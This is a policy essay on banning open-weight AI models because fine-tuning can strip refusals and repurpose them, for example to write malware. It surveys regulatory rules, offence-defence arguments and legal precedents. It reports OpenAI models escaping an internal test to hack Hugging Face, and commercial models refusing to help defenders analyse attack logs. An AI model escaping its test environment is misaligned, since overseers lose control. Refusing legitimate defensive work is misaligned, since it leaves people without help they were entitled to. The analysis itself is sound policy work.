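# Banning AI models because they could be modified for harm: the dual-use argument over open-weight AI

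## Open-weight models and the rule in dispute

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on a private computer and train it further, which can turn a model built for ordinary work into one used for harm. Some people conclude that developers should not publish such models. Others reply that criminals also use motors, computers and encryption, and that nobody should ban those for that reason. The dispute is over whether the mere possibility of converting a tool to serious harm is reason enough to keep it from everyone, a question that applies well beyond AI.

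### Weights, and what changes when a developer publishes them

A language model has two parts, a short computer program and a very long list of numbers called weights. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, the machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard (2024) prints the first ten weights of Llama 3 70B, a model that Meta had released that spring. The model has about 70 billion weights, with values such as 0.0005 and -0.0016. At two bytes each, they take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap hard drive. The program has fewer than 300 lines. It converts the user's words into numbers, repeatedly multiplies these by the weights, and converts the result back into words.

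Training sets the weights. The developer starts with random numbers, feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's guess at the next word with the actual one, and shifts the weights slightly towards the right answer. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned. This is the expensive part of making a model, and anyone who obtains the finished weights benefits without paying for it.

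The developer of a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users send their requests to those servers. The developer can therefore filter requests, keep records, close the account of a user who seems to be planning a crime, and quickly replace a model that turns out to have a dangerous flaw. Howard uses *release* to mean giving other people the weights and code, and *deployment* to mean running a system that uses them, so the developer of a closed model deploys it without releasing it.

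Once a developer releases the weights, it loses these controls. Anyone with a copy can run it on hardware the developer never sees, so the developer has no log to read and no account to close. Analysts at CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, contrast this with closed providers, which they say can monitor use "at least, in theory". The developer also can't take the model back. It can delete the file from its own website, but other people keep their copies and can pass them on. If it later publishes a version with better safeguards, nobody has to install it.

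A licence can forbid harmful uses, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) doubt that this achieves much. Their paper, *Beyond the Binary*, cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes that Meta's licence expressly prohibited.

Fine-tuning is the same training procedure, but it starts from the weights of an existing model and needs comparatively few new examples. It takes little computation because most of the learning has already happened. Howard puts the original model's share of the total computation at more than 99%. One of his examples is Dolphin, a derivative model (an altered copy) of the Chinese model Qwen 2 72B. Qwen's answer to a question about detention camps in Xinjiang was that they were a "complete lie". Dolphin, which was fine-tuned for about 0.03% of Qwen's training time, answered the same question by describing the internment of an estimated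 one million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims.

Most readers outside China will count that as a repair. But the procedure would be the same if the new examples were samples of malicious code or showed a model complying with requests it had previously refused. Developers commonly train their models to refuse requests for help with crimes, but that behavior is stored in the weights along with everything else, so anyone who has the weights can try to train it away.

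"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", although newspapers and legislators often treat the two as the same. Open-source software comes with everything a programmer needs to rebuild it. Many AI developers who describe a release as open publish the weights but withhold the training data or part of the code, so outsiders cannot reproduce the model from scratch, as Özcan and colleagues point out. The legal scholars Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) prefer the term "open spectrum AI" because openness comes in degrees. The weights matter most to the dispute over modification because an outsider needs them to change the model.

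### Dual-use items and general tools

In export control, *dual-use* describes goods and knowledge with both civil and military applications. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, uses the term in this sense when it discusses the "dual-use implications" of foreign armed forces and intelligence services potentially adopting open models. Writers on AI safety usually use the term more broadly, for anything that can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends, whoever the user is.

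Many items on export-control lists have a narrow function. A triggered spark gap, for instance, is a switch that passes a very large current in a very short time. Hospitals use it in machines that break up kidney stones, but it can also set off the detonators of a nuclear weapon. An official can define the switch by its electrical specification, ask the buyer which hospital it is for, and notice an order far larger than any hospital needs.

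Economists use *general-purpose technology* to mean an invention, such as electricity or the computer, that spreads through most of the economy and keeps acquiring new uses. Only a small part of its use is harmful, and that part can't be identified in advance by examining the technology or the buyer, so restricting the technology restricts every user.

Large language models look more like computers than like spark gaps. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and a single set of weights may serve a translator, a programmer and a chemistry student. But calling a model general-purpose does not settle the dispute, because a general tool can also be dual-use if one of its abilities is catastrophic in the wrong hands. Some AI models are not general-purpose, such as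 those trained only to design proteins or analyse viruses. These have fewer uses and fewer users, and officials could treat them much as they now treat the spark gap.

### Four possible rules

Suppose a company publishes a general language model that people use for letters, homework and everyday programming. Someone downloads it, fine-tunes it on malicious code until it writes working malware on request, and uses the malware to lock a hospital's files for ransom.

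The *modifiability rule* forbids releasing any model that someone could modify for serious harm. Under this rule, the company should never have published its model, even if the attack on the hospital had never happened, because such an attack was already possible on the day of release. The company's good intentions would be no defence. A regulator applying the rule would not have to estimate how likely the modification was, how much damage it added to what criminals could already do by other means, or what the public would lose without the model. Read literally, the rule covers a wide range of models, because malware is code and any model that programs well has learned most of what writing malware requires.

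Under a *risk-threshold rule*, the regulator restricts a model only if testing or assessment finds that its release, including the possibility of modification, poses an unacceptable risk. Testers, like the stranger, would have to fine-tune the model on malicious code, then measure how much more a person could do with the result than with the models and hacking tools already in circulation. That difference is the *marginal risk* of the release. The company may publish the model if this risk is small, even though the stranger's malware works, but not if it is large.

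Several people who want restrictions on open models argue for this rule rather than the stricter one. A writer in Tech Policy Press would ban open models that fail a safety assessment. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, called for mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. It said that whether open models carry extra risk should be established by testing "rather than be decided in advance".

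In practice, a threshold rule can work much like a modifiability rule. Özcan and colleagues would have developers open a model only when credible evidence shows that they can effectively mitigate its risks. If no safeguard survives fine-tuning, the developer of a very capable model will struggle to produce that evidence. A regulator who puts the burden of proof on the developer will then block much the same releases as one who applies the modifiability rule. The difference between the two rules therefore depends a good deal on who has to prove what and how high the threshold is.

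The *purpose rule* restricts only what someone designed, adapted or marketed for a harmful purpose. It allows the company's model but restricts the stranger's copy, and it would restrict the original too if the company had advertised it as a writer of undetectable malware. China proposed a similar rule in October 2026, in a draft list of export-controlled technologies. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), the draft would prohibit the export of technology for generating malicious code. How closely this matches the purpose rule depends on the wording. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry's stated concern includes systems "capable of" autonomously generating and modifying malicious software. A general model may be capable of that without having been designed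 for it, so an official who judged by capability alone would no longer be applying the purpose rule.

Under a *use rule*, the law punishes the stranger for the attack but does not restrict the model or the altered copy. Howard leans this way when he observes that theft, illegal racial profiling and helping to make illicit drugs are already crimes, with or without an AI model. He also proposes regulating deployed systems through testing, monitoring and human oversight, while leaving release unrestricted. This would affect a firm that built a commercial service on the company's model, but it would do little about a stranger who works alone and has no intention of obeying the law. Under either version, that stranger would face the police only after the hospital had lost its files.

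### Banning release, banning use and setting conditions

In public debate, "ban" refers to several measures that restrict different groups. A ban on release prohibits developers from publishing a model's weights. A ban on use by domestic firms prohibits them from building on models that others have already published. A condition on release allows developers to publish only after meeting a requirement, such as passing a test, registering or obtaining a licence.

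This confusion appeared in July 2026, when reports that US officials might bar American companies from using Chinese open-weight models set off a wider dispute over whether anyone wanted to ban open models altogether. Anthropic answered that it had never advocated banning open models. It also gave the main reason for keeping the measures separate, which is that a ban on use by American businesses does nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, "because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses." In the malware example, such a ban would force law-abiding firms to find another supplier but would not stop the stranger.

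Measures against models from one country also rest on a different concern from the modifiability rule. According to Just Security, a bill from US senator Josh Hawley would ban imports of all Chinese models, including open ones. Espionage or industrial rivalry may be good reasons for the bill, but ease of modification cannot explain why it covers only Chinese models, since American open-weight models can be fine-tuned just as easily.

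China already places conditions on release. Since 16 October 2026, exporters have had to register certain overseas transfers of technology while they wait for the final version of draft controls, AsiaOne reports. The controls would cover models deployed abroad that contain restricted technology, but would exempt access through websites and apps, where the developer keeps the weights. They would also exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases, presumably because it cannot be recalled. Two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, have registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a social-media channel affiliated with the state broadcaster, quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

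In the United States, the comparable measures are still bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any release of an advanced model. Such a licence is a condition on release as long as some open-weight developers can obtain it, but it would amount to a ban if the regulator set terms that no modifiable model could meet.

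As of December 2026, the most capable open-weight models are mostly Chinese and trail the best closed ones by some months. Kimi K3, which China's Moonshot AI released in July, was roughly level with the best public models of early 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds*. Governments disagree about whether to restrict such models, and the United States, China and the European Union have no general ban in force on releasing them. The US government has so far preferred narrower steps such as procurement bans, as Zhou (2026) reported in October in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. China's draft rules would leave most AI technology free to export.

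## The argument that models are like other general tools

Opponents of the modifiability rule usually argue by analogy with older tools. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Coursera, gives one of the clearest versions in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, where he separates a technology from its applications. Nikola Tesla's alternating-current motor was a technology, while a blender or an electric car that contains such a motor is an application. An official can work out how a blender might fail and write a safety standard for it. This is much harder to do for a bare motor, because it might end up in almost anything. Ng classes a trained model as a technology, like the motor, and calls it "essentially a piece of math". The model becomes an application when engineers use it to make something with a purpose, such as software for medical diagnosis.

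Ng was objecting to proposals that judge a model's danger by its size or by the amount of computation used to train it. He concedes that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one. But either could run the machinery in a bioweapons laboratory or power an armed drone, so he would regulate medical devices, biological products and weapons rather than motors. He repeated the comparison in a 2024 TIME article opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have made AI developers liable for certain harms. He wrote that the same motor can go into a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its manufacturer can't guarantee that no buyer will build the bomb. Nor can computer and pencil makers guarantee that nobody will use their products to rob a bank or write something illegal. He argued that holding the motor's manufacturer liable for what a buyer does would create "an impossible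 situation".

Jeremy Howard's case for regulating deployment and not release rests on a similar distinction. Running a model produces only numbers. In Howard's view, harm can follow only when somebody deploys a system that acts on those numbers, for example by sending the model's text to the victims of a fraud. He compares models with pen and paper, the printing press, computers, the internet and encryption. People have used all of these to cause harm, and the authorities tried to restrict several of them, yet hardly anyone would ban them today. These examples offer limited reassurance about models, because Howard's list includes only technologies that turned out well and omits others that governments have restricted, such as nerve agents.

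Howard's best example is Dolphin, an altered copy of Qwen that stopped denying the detention camps in Xinjiang. Chinese regulations aim to keep models like Qwen to "the correct political direction". The original model described Taiwan as an inseparable part of China, while Dolphin described it as a sovereign state whose status is complicated and disputed. Officials in Beijing might well call that change a serious harm, while readers in Taipei might call it a correction. So modification is not harmful in itself, and a regulator who wants to ban modifiable models must first decide whose definition of harm to use.

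The example also shows how awkward it is to assign blame for an altered copy. SB 1047's sponsor had announced that developers would not be liable for a copy fine-tuned with more than 25% of the computation used to train the original model. Dolphin's fine-tuning used far less, so, as Howard points out, the developer of the censored model would have been responsible for Dolphin's uncensored answers.

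### The argument step by step

Neither Ng nor Howard sets the argument out formally, but it comes to something like this:

1. Anyone who holds the weights of a general-purpose model can cheaply modify it for almost any purpose, including seriously harmful ones.
2. No developer can prevent this, or know in advance who will do it.
3. A rule against releasing any model that someone could modify for serious harm therefore forbids the release of every capable general-purpose model.
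4. People use these models for good far more than for harm, so forbidding them all would cost more than it saved.
5. Harm happens only when some person chooses to put the tool to a harmful use, and responsibility lies with that person and not with the toolmaker.

Conclusion: the law should forbid harmful uses and leave the release of models alone.

The argument combines a claim about overbreadth with a claim about responsibility, and a reader can accept either without the other.

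The overbreadth claim, which Howard used against SB 1047, covers steps 1 to 3. If a developer must show before release that nobody can put a model to harmful use, then no developer can release one, just as no stationer could sell a pen under the same rule. This seems right, since the company whose model a stranger retrained to write malware could not have published a good programming model that nobody could retrain that way.

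But overbreadth is an objection only to the modifiability rule. A risk-threshold rule does not require a guarantee, and most models would probably pass it. Step 4 doesn't work against such a rule, because it concerns models as a class. Open models as a whole may do far more good than harm even if one particular release does more harm than good. A regulator who can assess releases one at a time doesn't have to accept or reject them all.

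Step 5 is the responsibility claim. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, says most regulation already works this way, punishing the person who misuses a general-purpose tool and not its maker. Whether or not that describes the law accurately, the moral principle is appealing, but it conflates whom to blame after a harm with where to take precautions beforehand. A pharmacist who locks up opioids is not accepting blame for other people's addictions. Similarly, a duty to test a model before release would not make its developer guilty of a stranger's crime. Ng's "impossible situation" arises only if the law demands a guarantee or holds the developer liable for every misuse.

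Howard's observation that a model can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it has a similar limitation. A triggered spark gap can't detonate anything until somebody uses it either, but governments still control its export. Punishing the user also works badly when the user is abroad, undetected or dead, or when the damage is too great for anyone to repair or compensate for.

Ng would place heavier duties on applications that reach more people. A chatbot company with 100 million users can spread far more misinformation than a research project with 100. Using reach as the measure makes sense for misinformation, but an attacker who locks a hospital's files runs a system with a single user, which would put it in the lightest tier.

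### Where a model differs from a motor

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) gave an early reply to arguments of this kind in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accept that open release had until then done much more good than harm, both for ordinary software and for most AI. But they worry about a smaller group of future models that might help someone make a biological weapon or disable critical infrastructure. They think the history of open-source software is a poor guide for those models.

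Unlike a motor, a model may supply expertise that its user lacks. Someone who uses a motor in a bomb still has to know how to build the bomb. Ng replies that getting advice is easier than carrying it out. Anyone can ask ChatGPT how to win an Olympic medal, but winning one remains very hard. Making and spreading a bioweapon likewise takes laboratory work and much trial and error, and most of the biologists Ng consulted seemed to think it would stay hard even with AI. Researchers can measure how far a modified model narrows the gap between having advice and carrying it out.

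The Olympic comparison works less well for computer crime, which needs no laboratory. A criminal can download a model that runs programs and have it do much of the work as well as give advice. The security writer Joshua Saxe regards GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, as a turning point. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he calls it the first open-weight model widely accepted as able to carry out long tasks on its own.

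A plainer difference is that models are easy to copy. Someone who wants a thousand guided bombs needs a thousand motors, and somebody has to make and ship each one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) draws the same contrast with the cheap drones of the war in Ukraine. Drones also put a military capability within reach of people who previously could not afford it, but they need factories, supply lines, operators and maintenance. One set of weights can serve any number of people at once. Seger and colleagues estimate that training the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, and that running it on a 750-word prompt cost between 0.2 and 6 cents. Someone looking for one critical weakness in a piece of infrastructure may not need many prompts.

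However, a model that is free to copy can still be expensive to run. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for its large open model, Kimi K3. Few individuals own that much hardware. They can rent it, but the hardware's owner may then be able to notice what they are doing.

Release is also irreversible, and updates are a less reliable fix for models than for ordinary software. People update ordinary programs because the new versions work better, but a safety update to a model often removes something the old version would do. Seger and colleagues point out that anyone who wants that ability, whether a criminal or an artist who generates nudes, has a reason to keep the old version. They therefore recommend that developers keep some highly capable models closed, "at least initially", and open them if society's defences improve. In the meantime, developers could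 release a model in stages or give outside researchers and auditors private access.

The remaining difference concerns later points of control, where defenders of the tool argument have their best reply. Nobody can make a bomb out of a motor alone, so the law can control the explosives. Howard similarly suggested that if benchtop machines that print DNA could produce a dangerous pathogen, the authorities should secure those machines. He admitted that this would be a big job, but thought it smaller and less invasive than restricting all the world's computers.

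The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* contains an argument for the opposite policy based on the same mechanism. Its author agrees that much better screening of DNA orders would reduce the danger. But such screening is not in place, and until it is, the author expects many deaths from releasing models that can help people make bioweapons. The disagreement with Howard is therefore partly about timing, since such a model could be released years before the screening works.

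Making malware doesn't require physical items that can be restricted, such as explosives or a DNA printer. The last point of control is the security of the hospital or bank under attack, so much depends on whether its defenders gain as much from open models as the attackers do.

### Whether openness helps attackers or defenders

The dispute over this question intensified in July 2026. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reported that OpenAI models had broken out of an internal test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and many other companies then signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter to policymakers. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they argue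 that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argue that many teams with access to the same model will find and repair more weaknesses, that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

The break-in provided some support for the letter. Hugging Face's staff wanted AI to help them analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions of the intruder. They first tried commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the job with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. Commey, who recounts the incident, cautions that nobody has measured how often such refusals occur or how much difference GLM-5.2 made. The case also doesn't show that defenders need models to be publicly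 released. Commey suggests that providers could offer an emergency mode to identified responders, or that operators of critical infrastructure could hold a vetted private copy of a model, whether or not its developer publishes it.

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, gives broader reasons to expect defenders to do well. They outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. Skilled intruders could already get into almost any organisation without AI, so AI adds less for them. Models that can help with scams have been available for several years without revolutionising crime. Yet Saxe also acknowledges that attackers gained from GLM-5.2, because an open model comparable to closed ones removes a deterrent. Attackers who used closed models had to work where the provider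 could watch them and learn their methods and targets, and this seems to have held them back.

Ng expects defenders to benefit because people can patch a weakness once someone has exposed it. Ng makes an exception for a hostile state using advanced AI against a regional bank that has nothing comparable. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes the standard objection that an attacker needs one successful exploit while a defender has to guard against every one. It also cites early polling in which experts leaned towards the view that offence has the advantage, at least in the short term.

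A more useful way to approach the disagreement comes from the researchers Shevlane and Dafoe, whose framework Seger and colleagues adopt. To judge whether publishing something helps attackers or defenders, one asks:

- whether each side would have obtained it anyway;
- how well each side can understand and apply it;
- how many people will work on defences once it is public;
- whether good fixes exist;
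- how easily those fixes spread.

Attackers would probably find a flaw in ordinary software without help, but a patch usually repairs it completely, and most users get the patch through automatic updates. A flaw in an AI model is harder to repair because researchers often can't locate its cause, the available fixes are partial, and copies already on other people's computers don't update themselves. Seger and colleagues tentatively conclude that openness favours attackers more for AI than for software.

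That conclusion is about repairing models, but much of the industry letter is about using models to repair other things. A bank that uses an open model to find a flaw in its web server can patch the server in the usual way. The history of open-source software is a fairly good guide to that kind of repair, but a poor guide to what happens when a researcher discovers that a published model gives useful instructions for making a nerve agent.

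Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, replied that broad access seemed at least as likely to favour attackers. His main example was biology, where he fears that a sufficiently capable model could let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid vaccines. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, effective solutions would be slow to find and slow to spread, since a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and administered. Amodei presents this as a worry to be settled by testing. Both he and Nvidia have a commercial interest in the answer, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open ones.

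A developer can also try to give defenders a head start. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security weaknesses, ahead of leading American closed models. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company at first let only selected security partners use it, in controlled environments. Anyone can now download it, and Anthropic argued in a September 2026 report that this creates a major risk of cyberattacks, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

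Commey works out when such a head start is long enough. Suppose that defenders finish putting protection in place at an average rate of *μ* per year, that attackers obtain an equivalent model by other means at a rate of *λ* per year, and that the private period lasts *τ* years. The chance that a defender finishes before the attackers have a substitute and before the public release is then

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

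If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start works about 11% of the time, and even an unlimited one would work no more than one time in nine. A one-month head start would help more, if hospitals installed their patches during it, than a one-year head start in which they didn't.

### An expected-harm calculation

Ng recommends deciding such questions with estimates, by listing the steps that lead to a catastrophe, giving each a probability and multiplying them. His example is an AI system that exterminates humanity within a century. He puts the chance that a leading system goes rogue at 1 in 1,000, the chance that other systems fail to stop it at 1 in 100, and the chance that it finds the means at 1 in 100, for an overall chance of 1 in 10 million. The method is sound as long as each later figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. For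 example, a system that had escaped its developer's control might be unusually good at escaping notice elsewhere.

The same kind of estimate can test the tool argument. The figures here are invented to show the calculation. Suppose that, with unrestricted release, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone uses an open model to cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. If a ban would prevent half of that loss, it is worth $500 million a year, and society should adopt it only if doing without the models costs less. If the yearly chance were 1 in 100, the same ban would be worth $50 billion a year.

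| Yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe (invented) | Share a ban would prevent (invented) | Yearly value of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | half | $500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | half | $5 billion |
| 1 in 100 | half | $50 billion |
| 1 in 100 | one hundredth | $1 billion |

Suppose also that a ban would cost the public $5 billion a year in lost benefits, another invented figure. If the ban prevented half the expected loss, it would break even at a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000. Two people who agree on everything else could still disagree about the ban because one puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 and the other at 1 in 100.

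The answer depends on step 4 of the tool argument, that the public would lose more from a ban on the models than it would save. Someone could modify the model for harm in every row of the table, so a regulator can't use that fact to identify the correct row. It shows only that the yearly chance is above zero, not how large the loss would be, what share of it a ban would prevent, or how much value the public would give up. The comparison with motors doesn't supply these figures either, because a motor and a model may both be general tools and still belong in different rows.

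*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a forum post about bioweapons, bases its high estimate of expected deaths on what certain models could help people do and on the present state of biodefence. A critic can dispute either point with evidence. The estimate does not apply to a model that is only good at writing malware, let alone one that is good at letters and homework.

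A ban would prevent less harm if attackers could get similar models elsewhere. The British government's AI Security Institute found that the best open model for cyber tasks in mid-2026 trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. If one country's developers keep a model closed while foreign developers continue to publish theirs, the restriction may delay attackers by only about the length of that gap.

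Commey analyses how long withholding a model delays different groups from getting an equivalent. If members of a group find a substitute at an average rate of *λ* per year, the chance that one of them still lacks it after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). A public release at that point would give something new only to those still without a substitute. In Commey's illustrative baseline, skilled attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find one, and ordinary defenders about 1.43 years. After a year, about 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still be waiting, so release would help defenders more, provided that both groups can use the model equally well. In another of Commey's examples, with slower attackers and faster defenders, 82% of attackers and 22% of defenders would still be waiting, and release would help attackers more. Opportunistic criminals usually have no other way to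 get such a model, so in both examples they gain almost its full value from a release, and a ban would affect them most.

The benefits lost under a ban are at least as hard to estimate. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists cheaper development, local use where data must stay on the premises or the internet is unreliable, and adaptation to languages that large companies neglect. It also lists the use of open models for security work. A ban that took these tools away from defenders could raise the chance of the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

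Other drawbacks are political. Howard feared that if only a few companies had full access to the most powerful models, everyone else would depend on whatever narrow service those companies chose to offer, and that ruthless people would steal the weights anyway. Elizabeth Seger, whose 2023 paper argued for keeping some models closed, said in October 2026 that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor*. The dollar value of that benefit is hard to estimate, but leaving it out of the calculation treats it as zero.

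Commey then compared policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions about attackers, defenders, benefits and irreversible losses. Open release with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, permanently controlled access in 18.3%, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Commey chose the ranges for these assumptions to illustrate the mechanisms and did not estimate them from data, so the percentages are not probabilities. Widening the ranges raised the share for controlled access to 32.3%. Within the original ranges, controlled access came out best in 31.5% of combinations where the assumed benefits of openness were in their lowest quarter, and in 6.5% where they were in their highest.

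## How the law has treated other tools that can be converted to harm

Howard says the law punishes people who misuse a general tool and leaves its maker alone. That is true of video recorders and most hacking software, but not of some radios, gun kits and pistols. American lawmakers restricted those because buyers could easily convert them to a harmful use, and the restrictions also apply to buyers who would never do so. None of these laws goes as far as the modifiability rule, but several come closer to it than one would expect from the tool argument.

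### Video recorders, file sharing and hacking software

Sony's Betamax recorder, which went on sale in the 1970s, let people tape television programmes at home. Universal and Disney sued because buyers were copying their films. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the US Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. The majority held that a company may sell copying equipment that is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", even if some buyers use it to infringe copyright. Most owners taped programmes to watch later, which the majority considered fair use. Some producers, including the children's presenter Fred Rogers, were happy for families to tape their shows.

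This test is nearly the reverse of the modifiability rule, which keeps a model off the market if it can be used for harm. The recorder was protected because it could be used lawfully. Most tools can be used both lawfully and harmfully, so a judge's choice of test largely decides the case.

*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned two companies, Grokster and StreamCast, that gave away software for copying files directly between users' computers. The film studios estimated that nearly 90% of the files on offer were copyrighted. The software also had lawful uses, and the companies relied on *Sony*. All nine justices ruled against them because they had set out to attract infringers. They had courted former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service, and their advertising income grew with the amount of copying. The Court held that a distributor is liable if it promotes a tool's use for infringement.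 It added in a footnote that failing to install filters would not by itself make a distributor liable. That would help a developer who publishes a model with weak safeguards but does not advertise it to criminals.

In *Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026, the company knew about particular offenders. Cox sells internet access to millions of customers. A monitoring firm had notified it of more than 160,000 apparent infringements by its subscribers, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, and record companies argued that Cox's warnings and suspensions were inadequate. A jury had awarded them $1 billion, but the Supreme Court unanimously sided with Cox. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) explains that a provider is now liable only if it intended the infringement,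 which a plaintiff can show by proving that the provider induced infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but would have kept the older "material contribution" test, under which a company can be liable for knowingly giving substantial help.

The law firm Knobbe Martens sees potential implications for generative AI services. In copyright law, at least, the developer of an open model probably wouldn't be liable merely for knowing that strangers were retraining it for piracy. The principle may not extend much further, because copyright infringement causes financial losses that a court can order someone to repay, and these cases concern liability after the harm. Congress could also still regulate recorders after *Sony*, and in 1998 it required manufacturers to make VHS recorders respond to copy-protection signals. It could put conditions on AI models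 too, whatever the courts say about copyright.

Hacking tools are a closer comparison, because a program that finds weaknesses in a network helps both intruders and the network's own security staff. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on computer crime, requires member states to make it a crime to produce, sell or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as illegal access, if the person intends someone to commit such an offence with it. The drafters considered covering only programs designed exclusively for crime, but thought prosecutors could hardly ever prove this. They also rejected a version that covered every program a criminal could use. The article exempts authorised testing of a computer system.

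Security professionals feared that Germany's version, passed in 2007, would criminalise their ordinary testing tools. Several complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which dismissed their complaints in 2009 because the offence did not cover such tools. The court said that somebody must have developed or altered a program for crime, and that a program is not covered just because it is suitable for crime.

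Britain went further than the treaty requires. Section 3A of its Computer Misuse Act also applies to anyone who supplies a tool "believing that it is likely to be used" in an offence. Read literally, this might cover a developer who publishes a popular model and expects some downloaders to be criminals. But under official guidance, prosecutors should consider whether a tool has wide legitimate use, which makes such a prosecution unlikely.

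Article 6 is a purpose rule and would need little change to apply to models. It would cover a stranger who gave other criminals a copy that writes malware, but not the company that published the original model, and the police would still have to find the stranger.

### Radios and gun kits that buyers can readily convert

Congress took a different approach to radio scanners, which step through a range of frequencies and stop where someone is talking. Early mobile phones sent calls as unencrypted radio, so anyone with a suitable scanner could listen in. Eavesdropping on these calls was already a federal crime, but the police could rarely detect it. So in 1992 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment, to reject any scanner that could receive the cellular frequencies or that the user could readily alter to receive them.

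The FCC's regulations list, as examples of a ready alteration, cutting or adding a simple part such as a diode, replacing a plug-in chip, and reprogramming a chip from a personal computer. The FCC later tightened the rule to require manufacturers to make the tuning circuits inaccessible and to design the scanner so that trying to alter it would probably wreck it.

The ban did not end the eavesdropping. In December 1996, more than two years after it took effect for new scanners, a couple in Florida used a scanner to record a conference call that included House Speaker Newt Gingrich, and the recording reached the newspapers. Phone companies eventually switched to encrypted digital networks, which protected calls from ordinary scanners, both old and new.

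By the FCC's standard, most open-weight models are readily alterable. Fine-tuning one on rented processors takes more skill than cutting a diode, but it's not very different from reprogramming a chip. A ban on models would take more from lawful users than the scanner ban did, however. The scanner ban took almost nothing from them, because private listeners had no right to hear those calls. Manufacturers blocked one band of frequencies and left aircraft, weather and amateur channels alone. To do the same with a language model, a developer would have to remove its ability to write malware but keep its ability to write other software, in a way that survived retraining.

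The phrase "readily converted" has had its fullest legal treatment in gun law. Companies used to sell kits of unfinished parts from which a buyer could make a pistol at home, with no serial number and no background check. The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers any weapon that "will or is designed to or may readily be converted to" fire a projectile by means of an explosive. As Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Bondi, Attorney General, et al. v. Vanderstok, et al* (2025) notes, the definition expressly includes starter guns, which race officials use to make a noise. In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule that applied this definition to kits. To decide whether a conversion is ready, the ATF considers:

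- how long it takes;
- how easy it is;
- what expertise it requires;
- what equipment it requires;
- whether the parts are available;
- what it costs;
- how much of the item has to change;
- whether the process would damage or destroy the item.

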